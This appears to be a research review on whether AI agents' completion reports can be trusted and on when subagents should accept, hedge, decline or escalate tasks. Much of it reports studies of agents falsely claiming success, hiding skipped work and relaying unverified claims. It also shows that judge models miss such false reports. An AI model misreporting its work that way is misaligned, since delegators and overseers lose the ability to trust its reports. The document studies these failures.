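The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the environment with the state the task required to decide whether an attempt succeeded. Eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, made 9,876 attempts, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message, counting words such as "successfully" as claims of success and words such as "unable" as admissions of failure.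 By this method, the agent falsely claimed success in 616 failures (36%) and admitted failure in 753 (44%), and the rest were ambiguous. A manual check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, has agents run errands in simulated apps, such as those for payments, shopping and music, and test programs check what changed in the apps' data. An agent can end by writing "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of the 1,879 failed attempts with such an entry, agents marked 1,425 (75.8%) as successes. This figure excludes attempts that stopped without an entry. It also excludes two of the four agent designs, which always wrote "success" when they finished. The models were also much older: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder.

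On tau2-bench, the share of failures reported as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. On AppWorld, it ranged from 67% for Llama 3 to 89% for DeepSeek Coder. The overall range of 13% to 89% therefore mixes different models and tasks. Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a reasoning model, but its reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

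On AppWorld, agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures at the easiest level, 76.0% at the middle level and 70.1% at the hardest. At the easiest level, agents that falsely claimed success averaged 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure, so many that claimed success may have stopped too early. The higher share of false claims among easy failures doesn't make a report of success less reliable on an easy task, because agents presumably fail fewer easy tasks.

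A delegator that has read "done" needs to know what share of success reports are false. If every successful attempt on tau2-bench ended with a claim of success, then 616 of 8,762 such claims were false, or about 7%. The same calculation gives about 12% for the airline and shop tasks combined, and less than 1% for the telecoms tasks. In the telecoms tasks, the simulated customer could check the state of things independently, which may have kept false claims rare. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since only one of the three settings worked this way.

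*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested six text-based agents on altered web tasks. Four of them ended at least 99% of the tasks by declaring completion, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. When an agent says "done" almost regardless of the outcome, a delegator learns little from the report beyond the agent's usual success rate on such tasks.

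### Why a second model often misses them

Having another language model check the record of the work may not reliably show whether the agent completed the task. Advani tried this with five judge models and several prompts. On tau2-bench, no combination distinguished false from true successes with an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help.

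The judges appear to have treated confident closing language as evidence of completion. Three of them rated attempts with words such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, than attempts that ended with an admission of failure. A judge can reasonably believe an admission of failure, but these judges were wrong to believe the confident messages too, when the record of the agent's actions could have shown that they were false. The best judge improved from 0.58 to 0.64 when Advani removed the closing message.

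On AppWorld, where the agents wrote no closing messages, the judges did no better. Their best AUROC was 0.54, with a prompt stating that an agent can't change anything by only reading data. The judges seemed to treat a long, complicated series of actions as a sign of success.

Simple statistical classifiers, trained on past attempts with known outcomes, did much better, with AUROCs of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld for tasks that were not in their training data. If a person could review only 10% of the customer-service attempts, the classifier would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, though half of the classifier's alarms would be false.

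Advani's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models can do better, especially with narrower instructions. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, gave coding agents' reports and the records of their work to GPT-6 Astra. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, the model caught 60% of them. When told to compare each claim with the records, using a list of common errors, it caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The two studies measure different things, but asking for evidence on each claim looks more promising than asking for an overall verdict.

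### Mistaken, careless or knowingly false

Suppose the migration agent reports that its script works, and the script then scrambles the foreign addresses. The agent may have made an honest mistake if it tested the script properly on a copy that happened to contain no foreign addresses. It may have carelessly claimed success without running any test. Or it may have lied, reporting success after seeing the test fail. A better test copy would fix the first problem, and asking for evidence would expose the second. In the third case, the delegator has reason to doubt everything else the agent reports.

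Advani's study can't separate these cases because it compares only the claim and the outcome. Checking the claim against the agent's own records reveals more. Yang, He and colleagues did this for 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 reports (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. They also classified 339 claims that agents had withdrawn after a user challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, though it had often made real edits and the tests had passed.

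In one of their cases, a database migration, the agent had to give new, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes (structures that speed up searches). Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete." But if a table already had a certain kind of key, the program stopped before ensuring the indexes were in place. The tests were real, but they didn't cover that condition. This could be an honest mistake or a careless claim, depending on how much testing one expects.

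*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) counts a report as an overclaim only if the agent's own transcript contradicts it, for example if the agent says it read a file that it never opened. This largely rules out honest mistakes about the outside world, but the paper makes no inference about intent, so its measure can't separate carelessness from deceit. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) has the same difficulty with agents that act in a simulated physical world. Some of them reported success after making no progress at all. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to stop, and their behaviour fits both explanations.

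To show that a model knowingly made a false claim, researchers need evidence of what it had registered at the time. Anthropic provides some in its June 2026 system card, a report on its tests of two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 described an image that was missing from its input, while a tool that translates the model's internal activity into words repeatedly labelled the description as fabricated. Anthropic cautions that this tool can produce false readings.

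An easier test is to ask the subagent a follow-up question. Anthropic gave Claude models problems whose answers could leak from restricted files. When asked afterwards, models that had seen a leak admitted it in the vast majority of cases, so they had the information but had sometimes not reported it. Instructions that called using leaked answers "cheating" made the models less likely to mention it in their final explanation, which is hard to explain as forgetfulness. But an admission does not always show that the agent knew at the time. In one case that Yang, He and colleagues describe, the agent discovered its error only when it re-examined the code after the user complained.

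### Figures for current models

The June system card includes a direct test of completion reports. Anthropic chose transcripts of coding jobs in which the original model had misled the user and there were clear signs of failure, such as failing tests or missing features. It then asked each model to summarize the work. Earlier Claude models failed to disclose the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 did far better, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a guide to the card by the consultancy Digital Applied, puts Mythos 5's rate of dishonest summaries at 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes Mythos 5.1 as less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task.

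Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding work. Their own experiment gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI the same tasks. Agents had to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and say how they had scoped the review. All the files fitted within each model's context window. An agent got credit for a file if even one line found only in that file appeared in the transcript. The table shows how often agents missed at least one file, and what they then reported.

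| Model | Reviews that missed a file | Of these: claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
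| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |

Each model did 100 reviews, except Gemini, which refused three of the five tasks and did 40. With four open-weight models included, 67.9% of all reviews were incomplete, and 80.4% of those were misleading because the agent either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

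These rates are probably higher than in everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. Even so, the gap between these rates and Anthropic's 4.6% is large. A likely reason is that a failing test leaves an error message in the transcript, while an unopened file leaves nothing. Recent Claude models may have become fairly good at reporting failures they can see but remain poor at noticing work they skipped.

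In a further 1,200 reviews by Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them generally made reviews more complete, but when a review still missed a file, the final report did not disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some orchestrators may have repeated a subagent's false report. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

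Rates of false success claims are hard to compare across studies, partly because agents do not always report anything. *CodeActionBench* (2026), a test of robot control, found false claims of success in 15% of Astra's failed attempts, and in 34% and 27% of Opus's in two set-ups. Many of the other failures ended without any claim, mostly because the agent ran out of budget. Counting only failures with an explicit claim, as Advani did on AppWorld, raises the figures to 18%, 48% and 48%.

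### What a completion report should contain

A useful completion report covers what the agent did, what it tested, what it skipped and what remains doubtful. "Migration complete, all tests pass" covers at most the first two, and it could be literally true of a script that ruins the foreign addresses. The migration agent might instead return this:

```text
DONE      Wrote migrate_addresses.sql, version 3. It splits the address
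          column into street, city and postcode.
TESTED    Ran version 3 on the test copy. It converted 48,210 of 48,610
          records without an error message. Compared 200 converted
          records, chosen at random, with the originals: 198 correct.
          Both errors were among the 14 foreign addresses in the sample.
SKIPPED   400 records without a postcode, left unchanged and listed in
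          missing_postcodes.csv. Did not test how to undo the migration.
          Did not touch the live database.
DOUBTFUL  About 3,100 foreign addresses. Several hundred may be wrong.
          The sample had no errors in 186 domestic addresses, but this
          could still leave a few hundred among the other 45,000.
```

The version number matters because agents sometimes attribute the results of old work to new work. In another case from Yang, He and colleagues, an agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belonged to the previous version. The counts let the orchestrator check the report with little effort. It can run the script on another copy, see whether 48,210 records convert, and look at a few foreign addresses.

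Agents seem most likely to get the "skipped" entry wrong, so the orchestrator shouldn't rely on the subagent's memory for it. The orchestrator can supply a list of everything the job covers and ask for a status and a piece of evidence for each item, so that a missing item shows up as a blank. The "doubtful" entry should name particular records or conditions. A bare probability would help less, since the forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected after the work barely separated good patches from bad ones. With an entry like "Foreign addresses, 2 of 14 wrong", the orchestrator knows which records to check and can hold them back while it releases the rest.

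## When should a subagent accept, hedge, decline or escalate?

A subagent that receives a task has four options. It can accept the task and return the result as finished. It can accept but hedge, saying how likely the result is to be wrong, and where. It can decline and leave the delegator to make other arrangements, or escalate by passing the task to a stronger agent or a human. The best choice depends on its chance of success and how bad each outcome would be. A 60% chance of success is fine for a draft that someone will read closely anyway, but far too low for a script that will overwrite the only copy of a customer database.

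Suppose for now that the subagent makes this choice itself and counts costs as its delegator would.

### The reject option

Researchers in pattern recognition met a simpler version of this problem decades ago. A program that reads handwritten postcodes will sometimes find one it can't read reliably, and it may do better to leave that one to a clerk. In classification this is the reject option, and C. K. Chow analysed in 1970 how the rate of errors trades off against the rate of refusals. If an error costs L and a refusal costs D, a program whose best guess is right with probability p expects to lose (1 − p)L by answering. It should refuse when this is more than D, which means when

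p < 1 − D/L.

Suppose a mail-sorting program can refuse a letter and pass it to a clerk. If a misdirected letter costs a dollar and the clerk's time costs ten cents, the program should refuse whenever it is less than 90% sure of the destination. A subagent that can only accept or decline is in nearly the same position, except that attempting the task also costs something. If an attempt costs w, declining costs D, and a wrong result costs a further L, the subagent should decline when its probability of success p < 1 − (D − w)/L.

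### The threshold for escalating

A stronger agent can fail too, so escalating a task doesn't remove the risk of an error. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule that takes this into account. A weaker model works on a problem and can hand it to a stronger one at any step. The stronger model succeeds with probability q. Escalating costs γ, which covers the stronger model's computing and the delay, and an undetected error costs L. If the weaker model still has work costing w to do, the expected costs are

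finish the task: w + (1 − p)L

escalate: γ + (1 − q)L.

Escalating is cheaper when

p < q − γ/L + w/L.

Work already done does not appear in the rule, because the subagent can't get it back either way.

For the migration script, suppose q = 0.9, γ = 20, L = 100 and w = 5. The threshold is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75, so a subagent with an 80% chance of success should keep the task even though the stronger agent is more reliable. Escalating would reduce the expected loss from errors by 10, but the loss from escalating (γ) is 15 more than the loss from finishing the work (w).

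The threshold depends heavily on the cost of an undetected error. At a cost of 1,000, it would be 0.885, so the subagent should keep the task only if it was almost as reliable as the stronger agent. At a cost of 25, it would be 0.30.

Now suppose the subagent's true chance of success is 0.60. The expected cost is 30 if it escalates and 45 if it keeps the task, so it should escalate. But if it estimates its chance at 0.77, it will put the expected cost of keeping the task at 28. It will then keep the task, which raises the true expected cost by 15. Many of the overestimates that researchers have measured in coding agents are larger than this one of 17 points.

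If the same subagent had put its chance of success at 0.74, it would have escalated and the overestimate would have done no harm. An overestimate or underestimate does harm only when it puts the agent's belief on the wrong side of the threshold. For example, an agent that puts its chance at 0.70 when the true chance is 0.95 will escalate at a cost of 30, when doing the task itself would have an expected cost of 10. Overconfidence can do more harm than underconfidence, because keeping a hopeless task raises the cost from 30 to 105, while escalating a task the agent was certain to get right raises it from 5 to 30.

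### What a check changes

In these examples nobody catches an error. Suppose instead that the orchestrator can check the script perfectly and at no cost before it touches the live database, and that it sends any script that fails to the stronger agent. A subagent with a 60% chance of success then spends 5 on the attempt, and in 40% of cases the orchestrator goes on to incur the usual expected cost of 30 for escalating. Trying first costs 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 17, so it is now much better than escalating at once. The subagent should escalate without trying only if

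p < w / (γ + (1 − q)L),

which is 5/30, or about 0.17.

| True chance of success | Keep the task, no check | Escalate at once | Try first, with a free and perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95 | 30 | 32 |
| 0.30 | 75 | 30 | 26 |
| 0.60 | 45 | 30 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 30 | 12.5 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 30 | 8 |

The check also makes the subagent's self-knowledge much less important. It should try whether it puts its chance of success at 0.60 or 0.77. Even an agent that is certain of success but has no chance loses only the 5 for the attempt, compared with 75 when nobody checks.

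The stronger agent will probably do worse on tasks that the subagent has just failed than this calculation assumes, since many of them are hard for both agents. But the conclusion still holds for a subagent with a 60% chance of success. Even if all of the stronger agent's failures were on tasks that the subagent also fails, trying first would cost 23, still less than 30.

Imperfect checks help less than one might expect. A free check that catches half of the bad scripts lowers the threshold only from 0.75 to about 0.62, and one that catches nine in ten lowers it to about 0.32. The last few undetected errors matter a lot because each still causes a loss of 100. Any resources the check uses count as part of the attempt.

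The timing of the check matters too. If the script has already overwritten the old addresses and there is no backup, finding the error the next morning helps little. Declining and escalating therefore matter most where errors are hard to detect or undo. A coding subagent with thorough tests can reasonably attempt many tasks that it will probably fail. The same subagent should be far more reluctant to summarise a contract if nobody will compare the summary with the original. An agent trained to one fixed level of caution would have the wrong level for at least one of these jobs.

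### Where hedging and declining fit

A hedge is useful because it can show the orchestrator what to check. Suppose the migration agent returns its script with a warning that foreign addresses may be wrong. Checking those records costs the orchestrator 5 and catches 80% of the bad scripts. The caught scripts go to the stronger agent at the usual expected cost of 30, so a failed attempt costs 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100 = 44 on average instead of 100. For a subagent with a 60% chance of success, accepting with a hedge costs 5 + 5 + 0.4 × 44 = 27.6, slightly less than the 30 for escalating.

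With these numbers, hedging is the best option when the chance of success is between about 0.55 and 0.91. Below this range, the subagent should escalate. Above it, a check isn't worthwhile, so the subagent should return the script without asking for one.

A vague hedge does much worse. If the subagent warns only that the script "may contain errors", the orchestrator has to check everything. Suppose this costs 20 and catches the same 80%. Hedging is then never the best option, whatever the chance of success, because either escalating or accepting without a hedge always costs less. A hedge also achieves nothing if the orchestrator ignores it, which is likely if the subagent attaches the same warning to every result.

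Declining makes sense when nobody better is available. If the stronger agent succeeds at only half of the migrations from this kind of database, escalating costs 20 + 50 = 70. Suppose handing the task back costs 40 because the shop has to postpone its release. The subagent should then decline if its chance of success is below 0.65 and otherwise attempt the task. The delegator usually knows the cost of a postponed release better than the subagent does.

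### Waiting for more evidence

Shaikh's threshold is for choosing between escalating now and finishing the whole job, but a subagent can also work a little longer and then decide. Suppose the migration agent, with its 60% chance of success, first spends 1 of its 5 units of work converting a small sample. The sample converts cleanly 90% of the time if the full script will succeed, and 20% of the time if it will fail.

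The agent should see whether the sample converts cleanly before deciding whether to escalate, even though its current 60% chance of success is well below the 75% threshold. The sample will convert cleanly in 62% of cases. The agent's chance of success then rises to 87%, so it should finish the job. In the other 38%, the chance falls to 16%, so the agent should escalate. This plan has an expected loss of about 23, compared with 30 for escalating at once and 45 for finishing regardless of the result.

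The average of the two possible beliefs, weighted by how often each occurs, is still 60%. Shaikh proves that, in general, more evidence doesn't on average make an agent more confident if it updates its belief correctly. Waiting has value because good and bad news lead to different actions. If the agent would finish the job whatever the sample showed, looking at the sample would be useless for this decision.

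The full solution treats the task as an optimal-stopping problem, a type of problem in which someone has to choose when to stop collecting evidence and act. At each step the agent compares the cost of escalating with the cost of one more step followed by the best choice after it. Starting from the last step and calculating backwards gives a threshold for every step. Shaikh proves that such a threshold always exists if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once the eventual outcome is fixed. (Real evidence rarely is. Two worrying signs in a row often have the same cause.)

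The effect of waiting can be large. In one simulation, the weaker agent succeeded 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%. Each of 40 steps used few resources and gave a noisy sign of how the attempt would end. The simple escalation threshold, which ignores the value of waiting, started at 0.83. The weaker agent's initial belief that it would succeed was 0.60, so it escalated 62% of problems at the first step. The optimal threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when it jumped to 0.75 because no more evidence could arrive.

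| Policy in the simulation | Problems escalated | Correct answers | Computing cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent alone | 0% | 60.1% | 0.080 |
| Stronger agent alone | 100% | 90.1% | 0.150 |
| Simple threshold | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Optimal stopping | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The combined system beat the stronger agent only because the simulated stronger agent did equally well on easy and hard problems, and Shaikh gives that result no weight. A single fixed threshold, tuned to the simulation, got 95.8% right with the same amount of computation as optimal stopping, so a delegator may not need the full calculation. Waiting also stops being worthwhile when each step takes a lot of computation. When Shaikh made each step take ten times as much, the optimal threshold was close to 1 for the first half of the job, so the agent would escalate almost immediately.

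All of this depends on the evidence being informative. Several of the coding agents discussed earlier changed their confidence as they worked but got no better at telling successes from failures. An agent like that would use extra steps and learn very little from them.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Shaikh also proves a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If the agent uses the simple threshold, and its only choices are to finish or to escalate, its expected excess cost is at most

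L × (average distance between its belief and the correct belief).

The correct belief is the probability supported by the available evidence. In the migration example, the agent believed 0.77 when it should have believed 0.60, so the limit on the loss is 100 × (0.77 − 0.60) = 17. The actual loss was 15.

The limit holds only at the threshold where both options have the same expected loss. An agent with a badly chosen threshold can lose far more from a tiny error in its belief. In one of Shaikh's examples, the threshold is 0.50 when it should be 0.75, and a mistake means a loss of 1. An agent that believes 0.51 when the correct belief is 0.49 loses 0.26, although its belief is wrong by only 0.02.

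Nobody can observe the correct belief directly, but a version of the limit uses the Brier score instead. The excess cost is at most L times the square root of the gap between the agent's Brier score and the best score that the evidence allows. If the gap is 0.01, the excess cost in the migration example is at most 10 per task. Lowering an agent's Brier score therefore lowers the limit on its excess cost.

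Calibration alone doesn't keep these costs down. Agent A in the earlier scoring example was perfectly calibrated, but with the costs used here it would escalate all ten migrations, at 30 each. If an agent could tell which six would succeed, it would do those itself and escalate the other four, at an average cost of 15 per migration.

Confident errors are the most harmful. In another simulation, Shaikh gave some of the tasks that were going to fail the same signals as successful ones. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from 0 to 30%, the system's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The agent's escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, although it needed help just as often. A delegator that took this fall as a sign of growing competence would have been misled.

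Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a smarter rule for deciding. The proof doesn't quite establish this, because it puts an upper limit on the cost of bad beliefs but doesn't measure the cost of a bad rule. In the first simulation, the beliefs were exactly right, yet the simple threshold's total cost, including errors, was about 29% higher than the optimal policy's. It seems safer to conclude that no threshold can make up for an agent being confident about the wrong tasks.

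### A test on two small coding models

Shaikh then tried the approach on real models, with Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B as the weaker agent and the 7B version as the stronger one. Both attempted 257 short Python problems, and test programs checked their solutions. The smaller model solved 62.3% and the larger one 80.9%.

A statistical model estimated the small model's chance of success without asking it how confident it was. The estimate used the probabilities the small model assigned to possible next tokens as it wrote, such as the gap between its two most likely choices. When the estimate fell below 0.5, the small model stopped and the larger one took over. This happened on 37% of the problems, on average 29% of the way through the small model's answer. Together the two models solved 74.7% of the problems and generated about 2% fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because stopping answers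 early saved slightly more tokens than the larger model added.

The alternative was to let the small model finish every answer and then escalate the ones with the lowest estimates. To reach 75% accuracy, this method needed 41% more tokens than the small model alone. Shaikh counts tokens from the two models equally, but a token from the 7B model takes several times as much computing, so the saving in money could be quite different from the saving in tokens.

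An earlier version of the paper, which had no results from real models, had made three predictions:

- **Escalating during the work should beat other methods at equal cost.** The experiment supports this against escalation after the answer is complete. Shaikh did not compare it with a router that picks a model before the work starts, which was also part of the prediction.
- **The estimate should get better at separating successes from failures as the answer grows.** It did, with an AUROC that rose from 0.51 to 0.76, though it levelled off in the middle. The estimate is therefore at its weakest early on, when stopping would save the most.
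- **The advantage should shrink as calibration gets worse.** This remains unconfirmed because Shaikh did not test it on real models. It is also the prediction that matters most for overconfident subagents.

The experiment used a fixed threshold, so it doesn't test the optimal-stopping calculation either. It covered only one pair of small, fairly old models on one set of short problems. The method may also be hard to copy with commercial models, since many providers return token probabilities only after the answer is complete, or not at all.

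The larger model solved only 54 (56%) of the 97 problems that the small model failed. Both models failed the other 43, so even a perfect rule for escalating could not have raised accuracy above 83.3%. For those 43 problems, the right choice would have been to decline or find a different kind of help.

### Paid contracts

The threshold rule is useful only if an agent acts on its estimate of its chance of success. Barkan and colleagues tested this by offering models a series of paid contracts, each for one short Python problem. The model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. An accepted contract earned a dollar if the solution was correct and lost a dollar if it was wrong, and declining cost nothing. To maximise expected profit, a model should accept whenever its chance of success is above 50%.

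Each trial had nine contracts in a row, and the model could see its earlier decisions, its submitted code, the outcomes and its total profit. The problems came from two groups, 271 that every model had solved beforehand and 193 that every model had failed. Barkan and colleagues used each of the 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable problems once. Exactly half of the contracts were therefore solvable, and accepting all of them would earn nothing overall. Perfect choices would earn an average of 50 cents per contract. (The researchers adjusted the problems slightly for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later.)

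For nearly all contracts, a model accepted if its stated probability of success was above a certain level and declined if it was below. But all of the models stated probabilities that were too high on average, so they accepted too many contracts that they could not fulfil, which reduced their profits.

This is a fairly lenient test of rationality. The researchers chose the acceptance level that best fitted each model's decisions, separately for each amount of profit or loss so far, so the result shows that the models were consistent, not that they used the right level. The models also had to write the probability and then the decision on the same line. A model that has just written "90%" may be less likely to write "no" after it, and might decide differently if it weren't asked for a number.

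Some models learned from failure. Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted most contracts at first, but by the fifth it was accepting about half, which is the ideal rate, and its profit rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the end. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed close to zero, even though the instructions had told every model to treat failure on an accepted contract as a sign of overconfidence. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

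The models that improved mostly learned to accept fewer contracts, and became only slightly better at choosing which ones. Accepting fewer can still raise earnings. Suppose a model accepts 95% of solvable contracts and 85% of unsolvable ones, and earns an average of 5 cents per contract. If it instead accepts 62% of the solvable contracts and 38% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 12 cents, with about the same ability to tell the two kinds apart.

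Sonnet 3.5's forecasts fell much less than its acceptance rate. It kept predicting success more than half the time, but accepted only at a higher probability than before. Barkan and colleagues interpret this as risk aversion, which they found in every model. Here, risk aversion partly offset the inflated forecasts. A delegator that saw only the decisions might have thought Sonnet 3.5 was well calibrated, but would have been wrong to rely on its forecasts.

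The models in this experiment ran with their hidden reasoning switched off, for the same reason as in the forecasting test on single problems. The problems were also unusually clear-cut, because either every model could solve a given problem or none could. A model could have done well with only a general sense of which problems are hard, so the results are little evidence of whether a model knows its own particular strengths.

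### Guessing at facts

Barkan and colleagues' contracts have the same payoffs as a well-known test of factual knowledge, in which a right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point and a refusal scores zero. Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The current version, 1.1, dates from October 2026 and has 3,000 questions, according to the company's description of its methods.

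The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it didn't answer correctly, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

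The rate varies widely among leading models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 28 October 2026) gives 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's next models guessed more often, with rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 17 November 2026). The Gemini models ran at high reasoning effort and the others at their maximum.

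The best model, like the threshold, depends on how harmful an error is. The results below for three of the models are rough estimates based on the published scores. The last column shows the net score if each wrong answer lost four points instead of one.

| | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Net score | Net score if an error loses four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 46 | about 40 |
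| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 54 | about 40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 48 | about −4 |

With no penalty for errors, Opus 5.5 is the best of the three because it gives the most correct answers. With the standard penalty, Carbon is best. With the larger penalty, the two Gemini models score about the same, and Opus 5.5 would score lower than a model that refused every question. A model that could adjust its caution to the stated penalty would do better than these fixed results suggest, but the table can't show whether any of the three does that.

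The rates also change sharply from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate on the earlier version of the test fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. A delegator shouldn't assume that a developer's next model will be as cautious as its last.

The test gives some evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't know an answer. This matters when a subagent has to supply facts from memory, such as which postcode format a country uses. A model that guesses on most of the questions it can't answer will probably invent the facts it doesn't know, unless the delegator gives it a way to look them up.

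The test is much less informative about whether an agent can forecast its success at a long task. A factual question has one short answer, which the model either recalls or doesn't. A migration can fail because of a misread instruction, an untested case or a mistake at step forty, even if the agent knows every relevant fact. The agent can also look things up, run its script and fix it, so not knowing something at the start is no reason to decline. The test also doesn't measure whether an agent falsely claims to have finished work, since it gives the agent no task to carry out.

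Guessing isn't always a fault, either. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, it argued that a model should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in other settings, such as coding new features. This is consistent with how a check affects the threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% would be a good reason not to let it fill in missing postcodes from memory, but the orchestrator could still let it write a migration script and test the script on a copy of the database.

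## Should the subagent decide, or report and let the delegator decide?

So far we have assumed that the migration agent knows how serious an error would be and how often the stronger agent succeeds. In practice it usually knows neither. The orchestrator may know both, but it hasn't studied the foreign addresses.

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Subagent | The sample records, the odd address formats, how its own attempt is going | What an error would cost, whether a backup exists, which other agents are free |
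| Orchestrator | The release date, the backup, the other agents and their prices | How hard this migration is, whether "75%" from this agent means 75% |
| System that keeps records | How often the agent has succeeded at migrations before | What is unusual about this migration, what the shop stands to lose |

The subagent could refuse work it can't do reliably, it could state its chance of success and let the orchestrator decide, or the system could decide based on its records.

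### If the subagent decides

The case for refusal is that only the subagent has looked closely at the job. Suppose the sample contains addresses from forty countries, some with the postcode before the city and some with no postcode. The orchestrator, which picked the agent because of one line on its card, could find this problem only by doing much of the analysis it wanted to delegate. A refusal is also hard to miss, because a rejected task in A2A ends, whereas a warning in the text of a message may go to a program that reads only the attached script.

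But the right threshold depends on facts that the subagent lacks. With the earlier costs, a subagent with a 60% chance of success should escalate if nobody will check its work, but should try first if the orchestrator has a free and perfect test. The 75% threshold for unchecked work can also be too low. If the script will overwrite the only copy of the addresses and an error costs 1,000, a subagent with an 80% chance of success would accept the task at an expected cost of 205, even though escalating would cost 120.

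Refusal can do the most harm when no better agent exists. Suppose the shop has to move off its old database tonight, and missing the deadline costs 90. A subagent with a 60% chance of success should try, because the expected cost of trying is only 45. Trying is better than refusing whenever the chance of success is above 15%. But the subagent can't tell this job from one that could wait until Monday.

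A yes or no also hides how sure the subagent is. If it believes its chance of success is 77% when the true figure is 60%, it accepts, and the orchestrator sees only the acceptance. If it had reported 77%, an orchestrator with a record of its past forecasts could have corrected the figure.

### If the delegator decides

The best argument for reporting seems to me to be that an orchestrator can make a decision from a probability but can't recover the probability from a decision. It can also use the reported probability to change how the job is done, instead of just accepting or refusing. It can send only the foreign records to another agent. Even without a better agent, it can keep a copy of the old address column or release the domestic records first.

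Reporting fails if the orchestrator ignores the report. In the earlier example, returning the script with a specific warning costs 27.6 if the orchestrator checks the foreign addresses, but the expected cost is 45 if it ignores the warning. Escalating costs 30, so the subagent should rely on a warning only if it thinks the orchestrator is at least 86% likely to act on it. Pausing to ask for a decision helps because work can't continue without a reply, though an orchestrator can reply "go ahead" without considering the number.

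The subagent's choice also depends on who takes the irreversible step. A script that might be wrong does no harm until someone runs it, so a subagent that only writes the script can reasonably return it with a forecast of whether it will work. If the subagent will run the script itself on a live database without a backup, it should wait until the orchestrator acknowledges the risk.

### If the system decides

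*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to a controller, a rule-based program that handles routing, rather than to the subagent's language model. Each agent has its own controller and language model, and the network has no central orchestrator. The first agent to receive a task works out which two abilities the task requires, and each controller compares these with a list of its own agent's abilities. An agent with neither ability passes the task on without calling its language model, while an agent with one does its part and forwards the rest.

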